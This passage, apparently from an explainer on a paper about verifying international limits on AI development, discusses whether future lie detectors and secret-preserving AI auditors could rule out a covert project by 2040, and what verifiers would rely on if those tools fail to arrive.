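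Confidence about the later years also depends on tools that don't exist yet. The paper predicts that by 2040 reliable lie detectors and AI auditors that protect secrets would let each side rule out a covert project. One author puts the chance of such lie detectors in this scenario at about two-thirds. If they don't arrive, the verifier would still depend on informants, intelligence and inspections in the years when, by the paper's dates, a hidden project would be getting close to success.
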